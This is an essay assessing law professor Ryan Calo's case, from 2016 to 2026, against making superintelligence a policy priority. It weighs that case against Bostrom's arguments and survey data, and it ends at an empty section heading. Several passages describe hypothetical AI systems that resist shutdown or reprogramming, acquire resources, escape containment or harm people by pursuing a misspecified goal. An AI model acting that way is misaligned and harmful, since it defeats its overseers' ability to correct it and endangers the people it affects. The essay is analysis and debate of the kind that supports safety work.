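# Ryan Calo's case against making superintelligence a policy priority, 2016 to 2026

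## Who Ryan Calo is and what he said about AI risk in 2016

Ryan Calo is a law professor at the University of Washington who writes about robots, privacy and artificial intelligence. He helped start the American debate over what government should do about AI, and since 2016 he has steadily criticized the fear that machines will outthink people and escape their control. Calo considers that fear poorly founded and thinks it draws attention away from harm that AI already does.

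A *superintelligence* would be a machine intelligence far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some researchers think a superintelligence would pose such a risk and want governments to prepare before anyone builds one. Calo wants governments to start with *present harms*, the damage that AI systems already in use are doing through biased decisions, surveillance, unsafe products and lost jobs. His best-known objection, the *distraction argument*, is that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from present harms.

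### Career and funding

Calo earned a philosophy degree at Dartmouth and went to law school at Michigan. He then clerked for a federal appeals judge and spent two years at a Washington law firm before joining Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS). He moved to Seattle in 2012. By then he had published on drones and open robotics, and in 2013 he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about police drones and privacy. He also co-founded We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. Most of this work is about machines that people already sell or fly, and who is responsible when those machines hurt or spy on someone. He says he has no formal training in AI.

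In 2013 Calo founded the Tech Policy Lab with the computer scientist Tadayoshi Kohno and the information scientist Batya Friedman so that engineers and lawyers could work on the same policy problems. Microsoft gave a founding gift of $1.7 million, and Calo became the lab's first director. At the launch, the Tech Policy Lab (2013) described any corporate money as unrestricted gifts, with no promised results or products. Calo disclosed support from Microsoft and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations in the author's note to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), the essay in which he made his full case against the fear of superintelligence.

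The money probably matters little to the argument itself. In 2016 Microsoft was selling AI products, and such a company has more to fear from scrutiny of deployed systems, which Calo was asking for, than from talk of far-off machines. The disclosure still belongs on the record because suspicion of the people who issue the warnings later became part of Calo's own case.

According to the Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025), Calo has appeared before the Senate four times and ranked fourth on a list of the most cited American law and technology faculty for 2019 to 2023.

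### How superintelligence reached policymakers

The idea reached Washington through a book and some famous readers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system much more capable than people might, without any malice, pursue a goal its makers had stated badly, and that nobody might then be able to stop it. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the warning to a mass audience, and Boyle (2016), in *Experts weigh in on the bright side of AI*, named them as the source of the worry about "robot overlords" surrounding that year's White House events. Musk had also spoken to officials in person. President Obama told *Wired* that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", a remark reprinted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep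 very capable AI under control. When the White House invited public comment on AI in June 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's scholarly society, responded directly to Bostrom's book, writing that most AI researchers were sceptical.

### The Seattle workshop, 24 May

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted four public workshops on AI in 2016. Calo's lab and law school hosted the first, on law and policy. The other three covered AI for social good, safety and control, and social and economic effects, according to the University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016). The workshop on safety and control was held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 28 June.

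Calo made his most direct remark about dangerous machines the day before the Seattle event, and only a reporter's paraphrase of it survives. According to KNKX's *White House, University of Washington co-host artificial intelligence workshop* (2016), a local radio report, Calo said that some people worry AI could run amok and even harbour ill will against humans, but that he saw no evidence of it. It is unclear whether Calo or the reporter chose to describe the worry in terms of malice. A lack of evidence for ill will would not answer Bostrom's concern, which was that a machine could be dangerous because its goal was badly stated.

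KNKX quoted Calo on present harms. He described a person who finds themselves on a no-fly list and has no dossier to inspect, only a system that has combed through a mass of information and is "spitting out a likelihood that you're a problem". He asked, "How do you appeal that? What recourse do you have?" Calo thought the discussion was missing this kind of problem, in which software might work exactly as its makers intended and still leave a traveller with no one to argue with.

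Speaking as an organiser of the workshop, Calo said the government did not intend to regulate AI but to use "its many other levers, like coördination among the agencies and procurement power" (MIT Technology Review, *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party*, 2016). Another aim was to help the public understand where the technology stood and where it was going. The following week he told *Wired* that the public needed "an accurate mental model" of what the term artificial intelligence refers to (Stanford CIS, *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*). Neither quotation mentions superintelligence, but in a year of headlines about robot overlords, a call for an accurate picture of AI plainly tended to discourage concern about it.

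Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that many of the other speakers also wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that as software grew more complex "we will see more unexpected behavior". This concession is awkward for anyone who wants to keep the two subjects apart, because unexpected behaviour in complex software is much of what people concerned about general AI were worried about.

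The Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offers a recording of the afternoon and notes coverage by *The New York Times*, *The Seattle Times* and others. No transcript appears to have been published, so this account of Calo's position that day relies on the few sentences that reporters wrote down.

### The rest of the year: a report and two more platforms

Calo sat on the 17-member panel that wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, published in September 2016. It was the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that convenes experts every five years. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and nobody was likely to in the near future. Elsewhere in the report, the panel doubted that a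 race of superhuman robots was possible.

Calo was one of 17 panellists and was not responsible for every sentence, and the finding is limited in scope. The panel looked only as far as 2030, at life in a typical North American city, and set aside military uses. Its confidence also rested on the view that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application took years of specialised research and careful, unique construction. The panel also warned that a society that met AI mainly with fear and suspicion would slow it down or drive it underground, and so impede work on making it safe. This resembles the distraction argument, except that the harm is to safety research itself.

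On 13 October Calo joined a panel at the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, moderated by Obama's chief of staff, Denis McDonough. *UW law professor Ryan Calo to join experts at White House conference* (2016), the University of Washington's preview, gives the panel's subject as the role of regulation in helping to ensure that AI is safe. It also contains his only quoted comment on the event, a polite remark that he was "delighted to be a resource for the White House". The organisers streamed the conference live, as *The White House Frontiers Conference* (Wright, 2016) had announced, but no transcript of his panel seems to have been published.

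In May, Calo had been explaining the purpose of a White House event. He gave his own opinion, which was more favorable to regulation, in his reaction to the White House's AI report, published the day before the conference. He told a reporter that his "basic view" was that "someone is going to have to sign off on this stuff", especially where AI acts physically on the world. The excerpt in Stanford CIS's *Experts praise White House AI report but split on regulation* paraphrases him more specifically as saying that government should sign off where human lives are involved. In both versions, Calo accepted that AI could be dangerous and that somebody should check it before release.

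Calo's last event of 2016 was a workshop on robotics and AI at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on 12 December. He chaired the planning committee, and the agenda of the National Academies' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists him as giving the welcome and moderating the panel on security. The other panels covered economics, ethics and law, and policy abroad, and none was devoted to superintelligence. But one of the three speakers on Calo's panel was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook and by then perhaps the most senior computer scientist to take the control problem seriously. The agenda gives only the schedule, and no transcript has surfaced to show what the two men said to each other.

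### The *Nature* comment

The best 2016 source for an argument in Calo's own words is "There is a blind spot in AI research" (Crawford and Calo, 2016), a comment he wrote for *Nature* with Kate Crawford, a social scientist at Microsoft Research who had also spoken in Seattle. It came out in the week of the White House report, and both authors had helped to organise the workshops behind it.

The blind spot is the lack of an agreed way to assess AI's sustained effects on the people subject to it. Hospitals, courts, banks and employers were already using AI without such a method, they wrote. They cited evidence that the effects fell unevenly. An investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be mistakenly flagged by risk scores that judges widely used.

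Crawford and Calo sorted the existing responses into three kinds, all of them valuable in their view and not sufficient even together.

Crawford and Calo called the most common approach "deploy and comply". A company releases a system, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems that cause an outcry, as Google did in 2015 after its image software labelled a black couple as gorillas. This brings quick fixes, but it is reactive and lets firms test products on the public. They placed the new Partnership on AI in this category and warned that industry efforts can fall short without enough independent critics. Microsoft, which employed Crawford and had funded Calo's lab, was a founding member of the partnership.

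Designing for values starts earlier, with engineers identifying the people a system will affect, finding out what they care about, through focus groups for example, and building that in. Crawford and Calo wanted developers to do more of this. But the approach tends to take for granted that the system will be built, so it gives little help in deciding whether a courtroom should have one at all.

The last category is thought experiments, which is where the comment discusses superintelligence. It gives two examples: the machine that rules or destroys humanity, for which it cites Bostrom, and the trolley problem, a puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, which commentators had revived for driverless cars. The comment argues that such puzzles frame the moral questions too narrowly. Asking whom a car should hit does not address how safe it must be before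 it goes on the road, or whether the money would do more good in public transport. This is a good criticism of the trolley problem, but it does not carry over easily to Bostrom, whose claim was a forecast and should be judged on whether it is true. The comment does not argue that the forecast is false; Calo made that argument a year later.

Crawford and Calo also cite what Bostrom's institute considered superintelligence research as an example of a company's precaution. Under "deploy and comply" they mention Google's proposed "red button" for halting a misbehaving system, and their footnote cites a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau. In its submission to the White House, Bostrom's institute presented the same paper as joint work with Google DeepMind on the long-term problem of how to keep a capable system from resisting interruption.

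The authors proposed a fourth approach, which they called "social-systems analysis". It means thinking through all the possible effects of a system on all parties, at every stage from conception to regulation, using law, sociology, anthropology and other fields as well as computer science.

Police in Chicago used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study published that September found that the algorithm made those people more likely to be targeted by the police and did not reduce crime. Researchers doing a social-systems analysis would start with the history of the police data, compare it with what residents and oversight bodies knew about policing in the neighbourhood, and ask whether the burdens fell evenly. They would ask, for instance, whether the police were using similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

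In the other case, researchers had trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it advised sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records of patients who had needed further care, and the model classed them as low risk. The data were accurate and the model fitted them, so only someone who knew the hospital's admission rules could see the mistake. The authors wanted analysts to study such rules.

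Readers who remember the comment for the distraction argument are mostly remembering its standfirst, the summary line under the headline, which reads that fears about AI's future impacts "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The line refers to Crawford and Calo in the third person, which suggests that the journal's editors may have written it. In the body, Crawford and Calo make the weaker claim that hypothetical situations "have dominated the public debate". A topic can dominate public debate without drawing researchers away from other work, and they give no figures on funding or on anyone's time. They also note that many researchers who reject the idea of a runaway superintelligence still support putting relatively untested systems into social institutions. If so, fear of the future cannot be the main cause of the blind spot, because researchers without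 that fear have the same blind spot. Crawford and Calo ask funders to invest much more in social-systems work, but they do not propose taking the money from anyone else.

### The White House report of October 2016

The government's conclusion was close to Calo's on priorities but further from his on rivalry. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council described a feared sequence in which machines design better machines, their intelligence increases rapidly, and humans end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The Council thought general AI was at least decades away and concluded that worries about its super-intelligent form "should have little impact on current policy".

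The Council argued that government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified, because the best way to build capacity for speculative risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already in view. The one exception was its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which would be hard to justify by present harms alone.

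On this view the two concerns mostly support each other. The Council observed that fairness and safety are related technical problems, since in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and provide evidence that they have done so. Crawford and Calo's pneumonia model is a good example, since a hospital's lawyer and a researcher worried about superintelligence would both want to know why it was sending asthmatics home. MIRI, which existed to address the danger that Calo discounted, called the result "very promising".

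## The 2017 essay's case that AI does not threaten humanity

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap*, published in December 2017, Calo took a position on whether the fear of superintelligence was justified. The White House had left that question open in 2016 because its near-term advice was the same either way. Calo wrote the essay for the fiftieth-anniversary symposium of the *UC Davis Law Review* and meant it for policymakers, investors, scholars and students, especially newcomers to the debate. He called it "a roadmap, not the road itself" because he wanted to describe each problem without settling it.

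Calo sorts the problems into five areas: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. Most are present or near-term harms. He also raises questions that cut across all five areas, including how government can build its own expertise and which laws, such as those protecting trade secrets, keep outsiders from inspecting a system.

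Superintelligence is not one of the essay's five policy areas. It is covered in the last section, "On the AI Apocalypse", which takes up about four of the 37 pages. Calo needed to address it because, as he admits, a real threat of extinction would matter far more than every other issue he covers, and would make work on biased software futile.

Calo argues that AI poses no existential threat, "at least not in anything like the foreseeable future". The qualification makes this a claim about timing, which could weaken as AI improves. He calls the fear "oddly tenacious" but concedes more than that tone suggests. He acknowledges that established computer scientists put forward some version of the doomsday view at several events he attended. He also writes that no one can yet know for certain who is right, and that even a remote chance of catastrophe might justify paying some attention. He considers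 the opportunity cost of the worry a stronger argument than his forecast, but he presents the forecast first and gives three reasons for it.

### No path, few experts, no motive

Calo argues that nobody knew of a path to a machine that rivals people at all kinds of tasks. A program built for chess can beat anyone at chess, but nothing in the research on machine learning or related fields pointed towards modelling "even the intelligence of a lower mammal in full". The computer scientist Mary Anne Williams had once told him that, after decades of work on AI, robots were about as smart as insects.

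This was a fair description of the machines of 2017, but as a forecast it assumed that people would recognise the path in advance. In June of that year, researchers at Google had published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and presented it mainly as a better way to translate. The path was arguably in the literature already, but hardly anyone could have recognised it.

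Calo's second reason is that the warnings come almost exclusively from people outside the field, and he names Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. He cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had made the same complaint. A few footnotes later, Calo writes that Stuart Russell, from whom he takes a comparison with King Midas, is "among the handful of AI experts" to have expressed concern publicly. Russell, the textbook author from Calo's 2016 panel, is an awkward exception to the claim that the warnings come from outsiders.

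The point about credentials also counts against Calo, a lawyer choosing between experts. He may reasonably side with the majority of a field he does not belong to, but then he has to find out what the majority thinks. His account of the field relies on Williams's remark and on articles from *The New Yorker*, *Popular Science*, TechCrunch and NPR. He cites no survey of researchers in this part of the essay, although at least two were available.

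Calo's last argument is that even if someone built a superintelligence, there is no reason to think it would be bent on ruling the world unless its makers had programmed it that way. He borrows a remark from Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, that computers do not have testosterone.

Bostrom (2012) had already answered this in *The Superintelligent Will*, mostly by agreeing with it. He warned readers against attributing human drives to machines, then explained why a machine without any might still be dangerous. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have an enormous amount of that skill and have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal.

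Bostrom adds the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unaltered, improves its own reasoning and acquires more matter and energy. Power is therefore useful to it even though power is not its goal. People might get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use. Giving the machine a modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines one told to make 32 paperclips. If acquiring resources had no downside for it, it could go on acquiring them indefinitely to keep checking that it had really made 32.

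So the absence of testosterone settles much less than Calo supposed. But Bostrom's theses have limits. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals engineers will produce. Convergence applies fully only to a machine that plans far ahead and faces little threat from rivals. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worth the effort for a machine that has equally powerful competitors or no easy way to expand. Calo could have argued that nobody would build the dangerous kind of machine, but he argued that it would have no motive, and Bostrom has the stronger argument on that point.

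### Malice, accident and misuse

Calo next describes three ways AI might end humanity. In one, it wakes up and deliberately kills everyone, "out of animus or to make more room for itself". He attributes this scenario to Hollywood and finds almost no support for it in computer science. That dismissal is fair for animus, but making room is a different motive and close to Bostrom's point about resources, so Calo also dismisses part of the serious argument.

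AI might also kill everyone by accident, through a *misspecified goal*, which a system meets as written but with results its makers did not want. The stock example is Bostrom's paperclip maker, an irresistibly powerful machine that destroys the Earth by mining it for materials. Calo grants that the idea "has its attractions", since computers do what people tell them to do and not what people want. But he objects that the machine would have to be primitive enough to fix on a single arbitrary goal, yet advanced enough to outwit and overpower all of humanity. He finds that combination perhaps as unlikely as the malicious robot.

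The objection draws on an everyday intuition that anyone very clever will also have sensible aims, or at least more than one. Bostrom denies that this holds for machines. On his account, the paperclip maker need not be primitive in any way. It may understand exactly what its makers wanted but have no goal that gives it a reason to follow their wishes. He even thinks a single simple goal is probably easier to build into a machine than human values.

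Calo called the threat unlikely, which is compatible with Bostrom's thesis that it is possible. Neither man gave a probability in these two texts. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020, first version 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn claim only that it is plausible that the risk of destruction, including extinction, would not be very small. They say that they are assuming superintelligence this century for the sake of the analysis.

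Calo worries more that a person or group might misuse AI to compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets with trading algorithms or incite violence with targeted misinformation. But he calls the path from such acts to extinction narrow, and "for now the stuff of graphic novels". He gives no further reason for this view, and apart from the nuclear case, his examples would leave nearly everyone alive.

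Bostrom and colleagues describe a broader risk, in which superintelligence could help people discover a biological or nanotechnological weapon that is cheap and easy to build once invented. The world would then have to stop everyone who might want one. This could happen even if only some users, and not the machine itself, had strange goals, so Calo was wise to include the qualifier "for now."

In one footnote, Calo criticizes Bostrom personally, noting that Bostrom has also argued that we are probably all living in a computer simulation made by our distant descendants. If AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to make the simulation, so Calo concludes that Bostrom "is wrong about something".

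The joke is good, but it misrepresents Bostrom's argument. His 2003 paper concluded that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations, civilisations able to run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument does not establish which, and extinction by AI would fit the first. Bostrom also did not think a malignant superintelligence was inevitable, as Calo himself says in the main text on the same page, and a person can consistently think two outcomes are each possible even if they cannot both happen.

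### The car in the garage

Calo took accidents much more seriously when they threatened a single household. In *Keynote Address*, a 2018 talk to a Seattle University law symposium on the "singularity", he asked his audience to imagine a driverless hybrid car. Its engineers tell it to run as efficiently as possible and let it experiment, but they also tell it to obey traffic law and protect its passengers and pedestrians. The car learns that it is more efficient on days when it starts with a full battery, so at night it runs its petrol engine to charge up, and the fumes kill everyone in the house. In the version he told a reporter, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, the car was in the garage and its owners had forgotten to plug it in.

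Calo thought the engineers could credibly say they had never imagined this kind of accident. Tort law makes people pay for injuries they cause, but courts generally require the kind of harm to have been foreseeable, even under strict liability, where the victim need not prove carelessness. In 1954, for example, a Washington court excused a company whose blasting had frightened mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. Criminal law is even harder to apply because it usually requires intent. Calo feared a series of "victims without perpetrators" and asked how long the law would tolerate it.

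Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, had already named *emergent behaviour* as one of the essential qualities of robots, meaning useful or harmful conduct that a system's makers neither intended nor foresaw. Engineers often set a goal and let the system work out how to reach it, because this saves writing code for every step and sometimes produces a solution that no person would have reached. Gillette reportedly got a patentable toothbrush design this way. Calo avoided the word "autonomy" because he saw nothing like intent in the robots of the time.

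The same quality could hurt people, and Calo suggested ways the law might respond. Legislators might make it a minor offence to put a physically dangerous system into use, which would apply only if the harm occurred. Courts might rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk in advance, as environmental and financial regulators do. The law professor Jack Balkin (2015) agreed in a reply, *The Path of Robotics Law*, that such behaviour may be unpredictable. He listed how to divide rights and responsibilities among the humans involved as the first problem.

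The hybrid car has a misspecified goal in the same sense as the paperclip maker. It follows its makers' instructions, within the limits they set, and the result horrifies them. It also combines the two qualities that Calo found so implausible together: it is intelligent enough to devise a charging strategy nobody had thought of, but either not intelligent enough or too indifferent to take into account that its owners would rather live. Yet Calo offered the car as a near-term prospect. If the combination is believable in a car, its oddness is a poor reason to dismiss it in other systems.

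The two cases differ in the machine's power, since the car cannot outwit anyone. After the first deaths, its maker would recall the model, engineers would add a rule about enclosed spaces, and a court would decide who pays. These remedies depend on people surviving the mistake and on the machine letting them correct it. Bostrom's convergence thesis gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently capable machine would let them, since being switched off or reprogrammed would keep it from its goal. The fault is the same in kind and differs in scale, but at some point the harm is too great for tort law to remedy, because nobody is left alive to bring a claim. Calo does not say where that point lies or why machines will not reach it.

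Someone in the Seattle audience came close to asking whether Calo's confidence in the common law depended on robots developing slowly. Calo replied that the change might be enormous, and that he was "sort of professionally betting on that", but that law and government had absorbed big changes before. He mentioned the growth of negligence law with the railways and the smallpox vaccine's part in creating modern public agencies, but lawmakers had decades to adjust to both.

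### How his forecasts had fared by late 2026

Calo's clearest wrong prediction was about writing. In the keynote, he described how the journalist Daniela Hernandez had trained an AI to write erotica. He called the result "very, very bad" and used it as an example of what machines were not even close to doing and would not do for a very long time. Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write a readable story on request. As of late 2026, readers often cannot tell machine prose from a person's.

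Researchers also expected progress here to be slower than it was, but they at least gave dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed machine learning researchers. Respondents expected AI to outdo humans at high-school essays by 2026, which happened earlier than that, and to write a bestselling book by 2049.

The claim that no path led to general machine intelligence is also out of date. In late 2026 a single model can write software, prove new theorems, translate and discuss case law without having been built separately for each task. These models are not better than people at everything, and perhaps none of them reproduces the intelligence of a rat "in full", but that turned out to be a poor test of how close AI was to these other abilities.

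Calo had already described himself in 2015 as conservative about the technology, expecting robotics to advance mostly by solving known problems and cutting costs. He contrasted himself with Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who thought in the 1960s that computers would eventually do almost everything people can but would not change society much. Simon's view of the technology was closer to correct than Calo's.

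Calo's figure of "hundreds of years" is harder to assess. He attributes it to "the mainstream AI community" without a footnote, and it refers to the time before anyone understands how to make machines that can form an intent to harm. The surveys asked instead about human-level ability, which respondents expected much sooner. Grace and colleagues reported an even chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached a high general level. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported another survey, from late 2019, in which researchers again gave even odds of human-level machines by 2060.

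The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave 45 years for machines to beat people at every task. Such machines would presumably be better at planning harm too, so Calo's figure misstated what the field believed when he wrote it. But the same researchers gave 120 years for the automation of all human jobs, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate for all tasks and suggests that nobody's dates deserved much trust. The North Americans among them also expected everything much later than the Asians did, and the AI people Calo knew may really have spoken of centuries. Whether today's models intend anything is still disputed, so the figure can't be clearly judged right or wrong as a forecast.

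Calo's remark about "a hundred, 300 years, if ever" referred to robots going door to door to kill people, an image he took from Musk. This has not happened, and the dates are too far off to check. Bostrom had not predicted it either. But Calo's sense of how far off it was came from the same outdated picture of narrow, slow-moving machines.

None of this proves that AI will kill everyone, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis helps explain why. If any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a gain in intelligence is not evidence that a machine's goals are good or bad. For a misspecified goal to lead to extinction, capable machines would also have to pursue aims over long periods, the aims would have to be wrong in a way that mattered, and people would have to miss the error or be unable to correct it. A person can expect capable machines and doubt that these other conditions will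 be met. The researchers in the survey Horowitz reported, for example, were notably optimistic about what human-level AI would do for society.

The gains in capability take away Calo's easiest defence, which was that the machines in question were centuries off. Because he thought so in 2017, he hardly needed to argue about the later steps. His case against an accidental extinction now rests on his claims about motive and about the paperclip maker's odd mix of qualities, which he supported with a joke about testosterone and a personal judgement of what was likely.

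## His statements since the extinction warning of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *extinction statement*. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and classed the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier an open letter had asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement, including a sitting member of Congress, a former state supreme court justice and many technology executives, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI. Hundreds of the signers listed themselves as AI scientists.

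Calo replied in an opinion article for Undark, an online science magazine. He knew and respected many of the signers, some of whom were his mentors and friends, and he thought most were "genuinely concerned". But he was almost certain that market forces had also played a part, and he devoted much more of the article to what the industry stood to gain than to whether the warning was true.

### A shorter forecast

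Calo described two catastrophes the signers might imagine. In one, an AI becomes conscious and tries to wipe people out. In the other, which he found slightly more plausible, people give AI vast control over infrastructure, defence and markets, and a run of freak events then destroys civilisation. He called the risk of either "low" because he saw "no obvious path" from current models, which predict the next word, sound or pixel, to an AI that could "form a hostile intent or circumvent our every effort to contain it".

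In 2017 Calo saw no path to a machine that rivals people at all kinds of tasks. Six years later he conceded that chatbots and image generators "can do amazing things", and he now placed the gap between those abilities and an AI that turns hostile or escapes. That was a reasonable retreat. But his two scenarios leave out the misspecified goal, which he had discussed in 2017 and which can make an AI dangerous without hostile intent. His point about containment does apply to that danger, though he supports the point only by describing how the models work.

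Describing a language model as a next-word predictor gives little reason to expect that a system will stay contained. Language models are first trained to predict the next word, but one can infer little from that about what a model has to learn to do it well. A model that can do arithmetic, for example, will predict the next line of a calculation better than one that can't. Companies also train their models further by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Calo was still using the description in 2024 to explain how software infers private facts from public data, and it was adequate for that purpose.

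"Low" is also vague without a number. The Dispatch reported a 2022 survey of recently published AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 percent. Someone could call that low and still refuse to board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

### What the industry stood to gain

Calo asked in Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and offered two possible answers.

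Calo argued that addressing a distant threat costs companies less than addressing a present one. Correcting biased systems, or compensating for lost jobs and environmental damage, takes staff and money, and he noted that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. He expected action against extinction to amount to vague whitepapers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers", and donations to computer science labs willing to talk about the far future, and he called all this a pittance.

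His other answer was "Doomsaying is great marketing." A product that could end the human race must be very powerful, so a business or school that hears the warning may worry mostly about not having it. Governments may reason the same way and decide that China must not develop it first. Calo found it telling that Altman signed the statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave the European Union if EU rules became too burdensome.

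The Altman example is good evidence about Altman, but the general theory is harder to defend because the two motives conflict. To help sell the product without burdening the company, the warning must persuade people that the danger is real yet lead to very little action. People who believe the danger is real may want to stop the company.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, where Calo also testified, then-senator J. D. Vance complained that the heads of large technology companies kept describing terrible dangers and urging Congress to regulate as fast as possible. He suspected that the resulting rules would protect those companies from smaller rivals (*The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, 2025). Calo thought the warnings would bring the industry easier rules, while Vance thought they would bring rules only the biggest firms could meet. Either could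 be right about a particular company. But if both outcomes count as serving the industry, the theory that the warnings are self-interested doesn't predict which kind of rules will follow.

Calo's guess about the cost has also held up poorly. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggested that the industry should slow down, as the Associated Press reporter Veiga wrote in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Slowing down would cost such a company far more than a series of workshops. Readers can still be suspicious, though, because the suggestion costs little until somebody acts on it.

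### Does the motive matter?

A claim can be true even if the person making it has a selfish motive. A tobacco company that warned people about a rival's cigarettes would be acting in its own interest, but it would still be right about the cigarettes. Finding out whether AI could cause extinction requires examining the machines and the arguments about them.

Calo has a better case here than this rule suggests, because motive does bear on how far to trust a person's word. The extinction statement contains no argument, and all its force comes from its signatories, so it is fair to ask what they might gain. The same question would be a poor reply to Bostrom's work on goals, which readers can check step by step without knowing anything about him.

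Even as a reason for distrust, the point applies unevenly. The signers came from universities and civil society as well as industry, and a professor is in a different position from an executive with shares to sell. Calo's concession that most were sincere weakens the point further. He may mean that interests shape what people sincerely believe, which is often true, but it is just as true of those who study present harms. Calo's own ties are not a reason to dismiss his 2024 Senate testimony on privacy, in which he disclosed that he occasionally advises companies, works with a law firm and sits on the board of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank.

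A reader replied in the comments under the article, "Maybe they want you to believe it because they believe it." The reader added that the signers might see a problem no company could solve alone, so all of them had to agree to hold back. The reader also pointed out that not developing AI would prevent the other harms on Calo's list.

The surveys support this reply. In the 2022 survey that The Dispatch described, 82 percent of the researchers were concerned about risks from "highly advanced AI" and 69 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Surveys in 2013 and 2016 had similar results. Answering a survey does little to promote a product, and the earliest answers came a decade before the statement. The results show that the worry was widespread and probably honest. They don't show that it was correct, and many of the same researchers expected AI to turn out well.

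### From outsiders to insiders

In 2017 Calo had discounted the warnings because they came almost exclusively from people outside AI, but in 2023 he distrusted them because they came from the people "building, deploying, and profiting from AI". Together, these objections leave hardly anyone whose warning he would have to take at face value.

The change is partly a response to events, since far more AI researchers were warning the public in 2023 than in 2017, and Calo was right to notice. But if a lack of expertise was a reason to discount the earlier warnings, then the fact that experts were now giving them should have counted in their favour, at least a little. The article in Undark gives Calo's new objection without mentioning the old one.

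The old objection was also weaker than it looked at the time. Stuart Russell, whom Calo had treated as an exception, had joined Hawking in a public warning in 2014. Calo could also have consulted a long review of prominent researchers' views on the danger, which Krakovna (2015) had pointed readers to in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* two years before his essay. The review's compiler, the blogger Scott Alexander, had included only well-respected scientists in industry and professors at good universities with many highly cited papers.

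Calo's own view of scholarship creates another difficulty. Calo, a law professor who works with engineers, believes that one discipline can settle few interesting questions about technology, according to the University of Washington's *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026). This belief makes it hard for him to dismiss an argument because it comes from a philosopher.

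On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) described the resignation as the main trigger for that month's alarm. Franzen shared Calo's doubts about extinction and worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. But experts are most credible when they lose something by speaking, and Coxon may be an example. He gave up his job and called his former employers irresponsible, so he was unlikely to be promoting them. He could be mistaken, but the two motives Calo proposed don't explain his warning.

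### The Seattle panel of 6 June 2023

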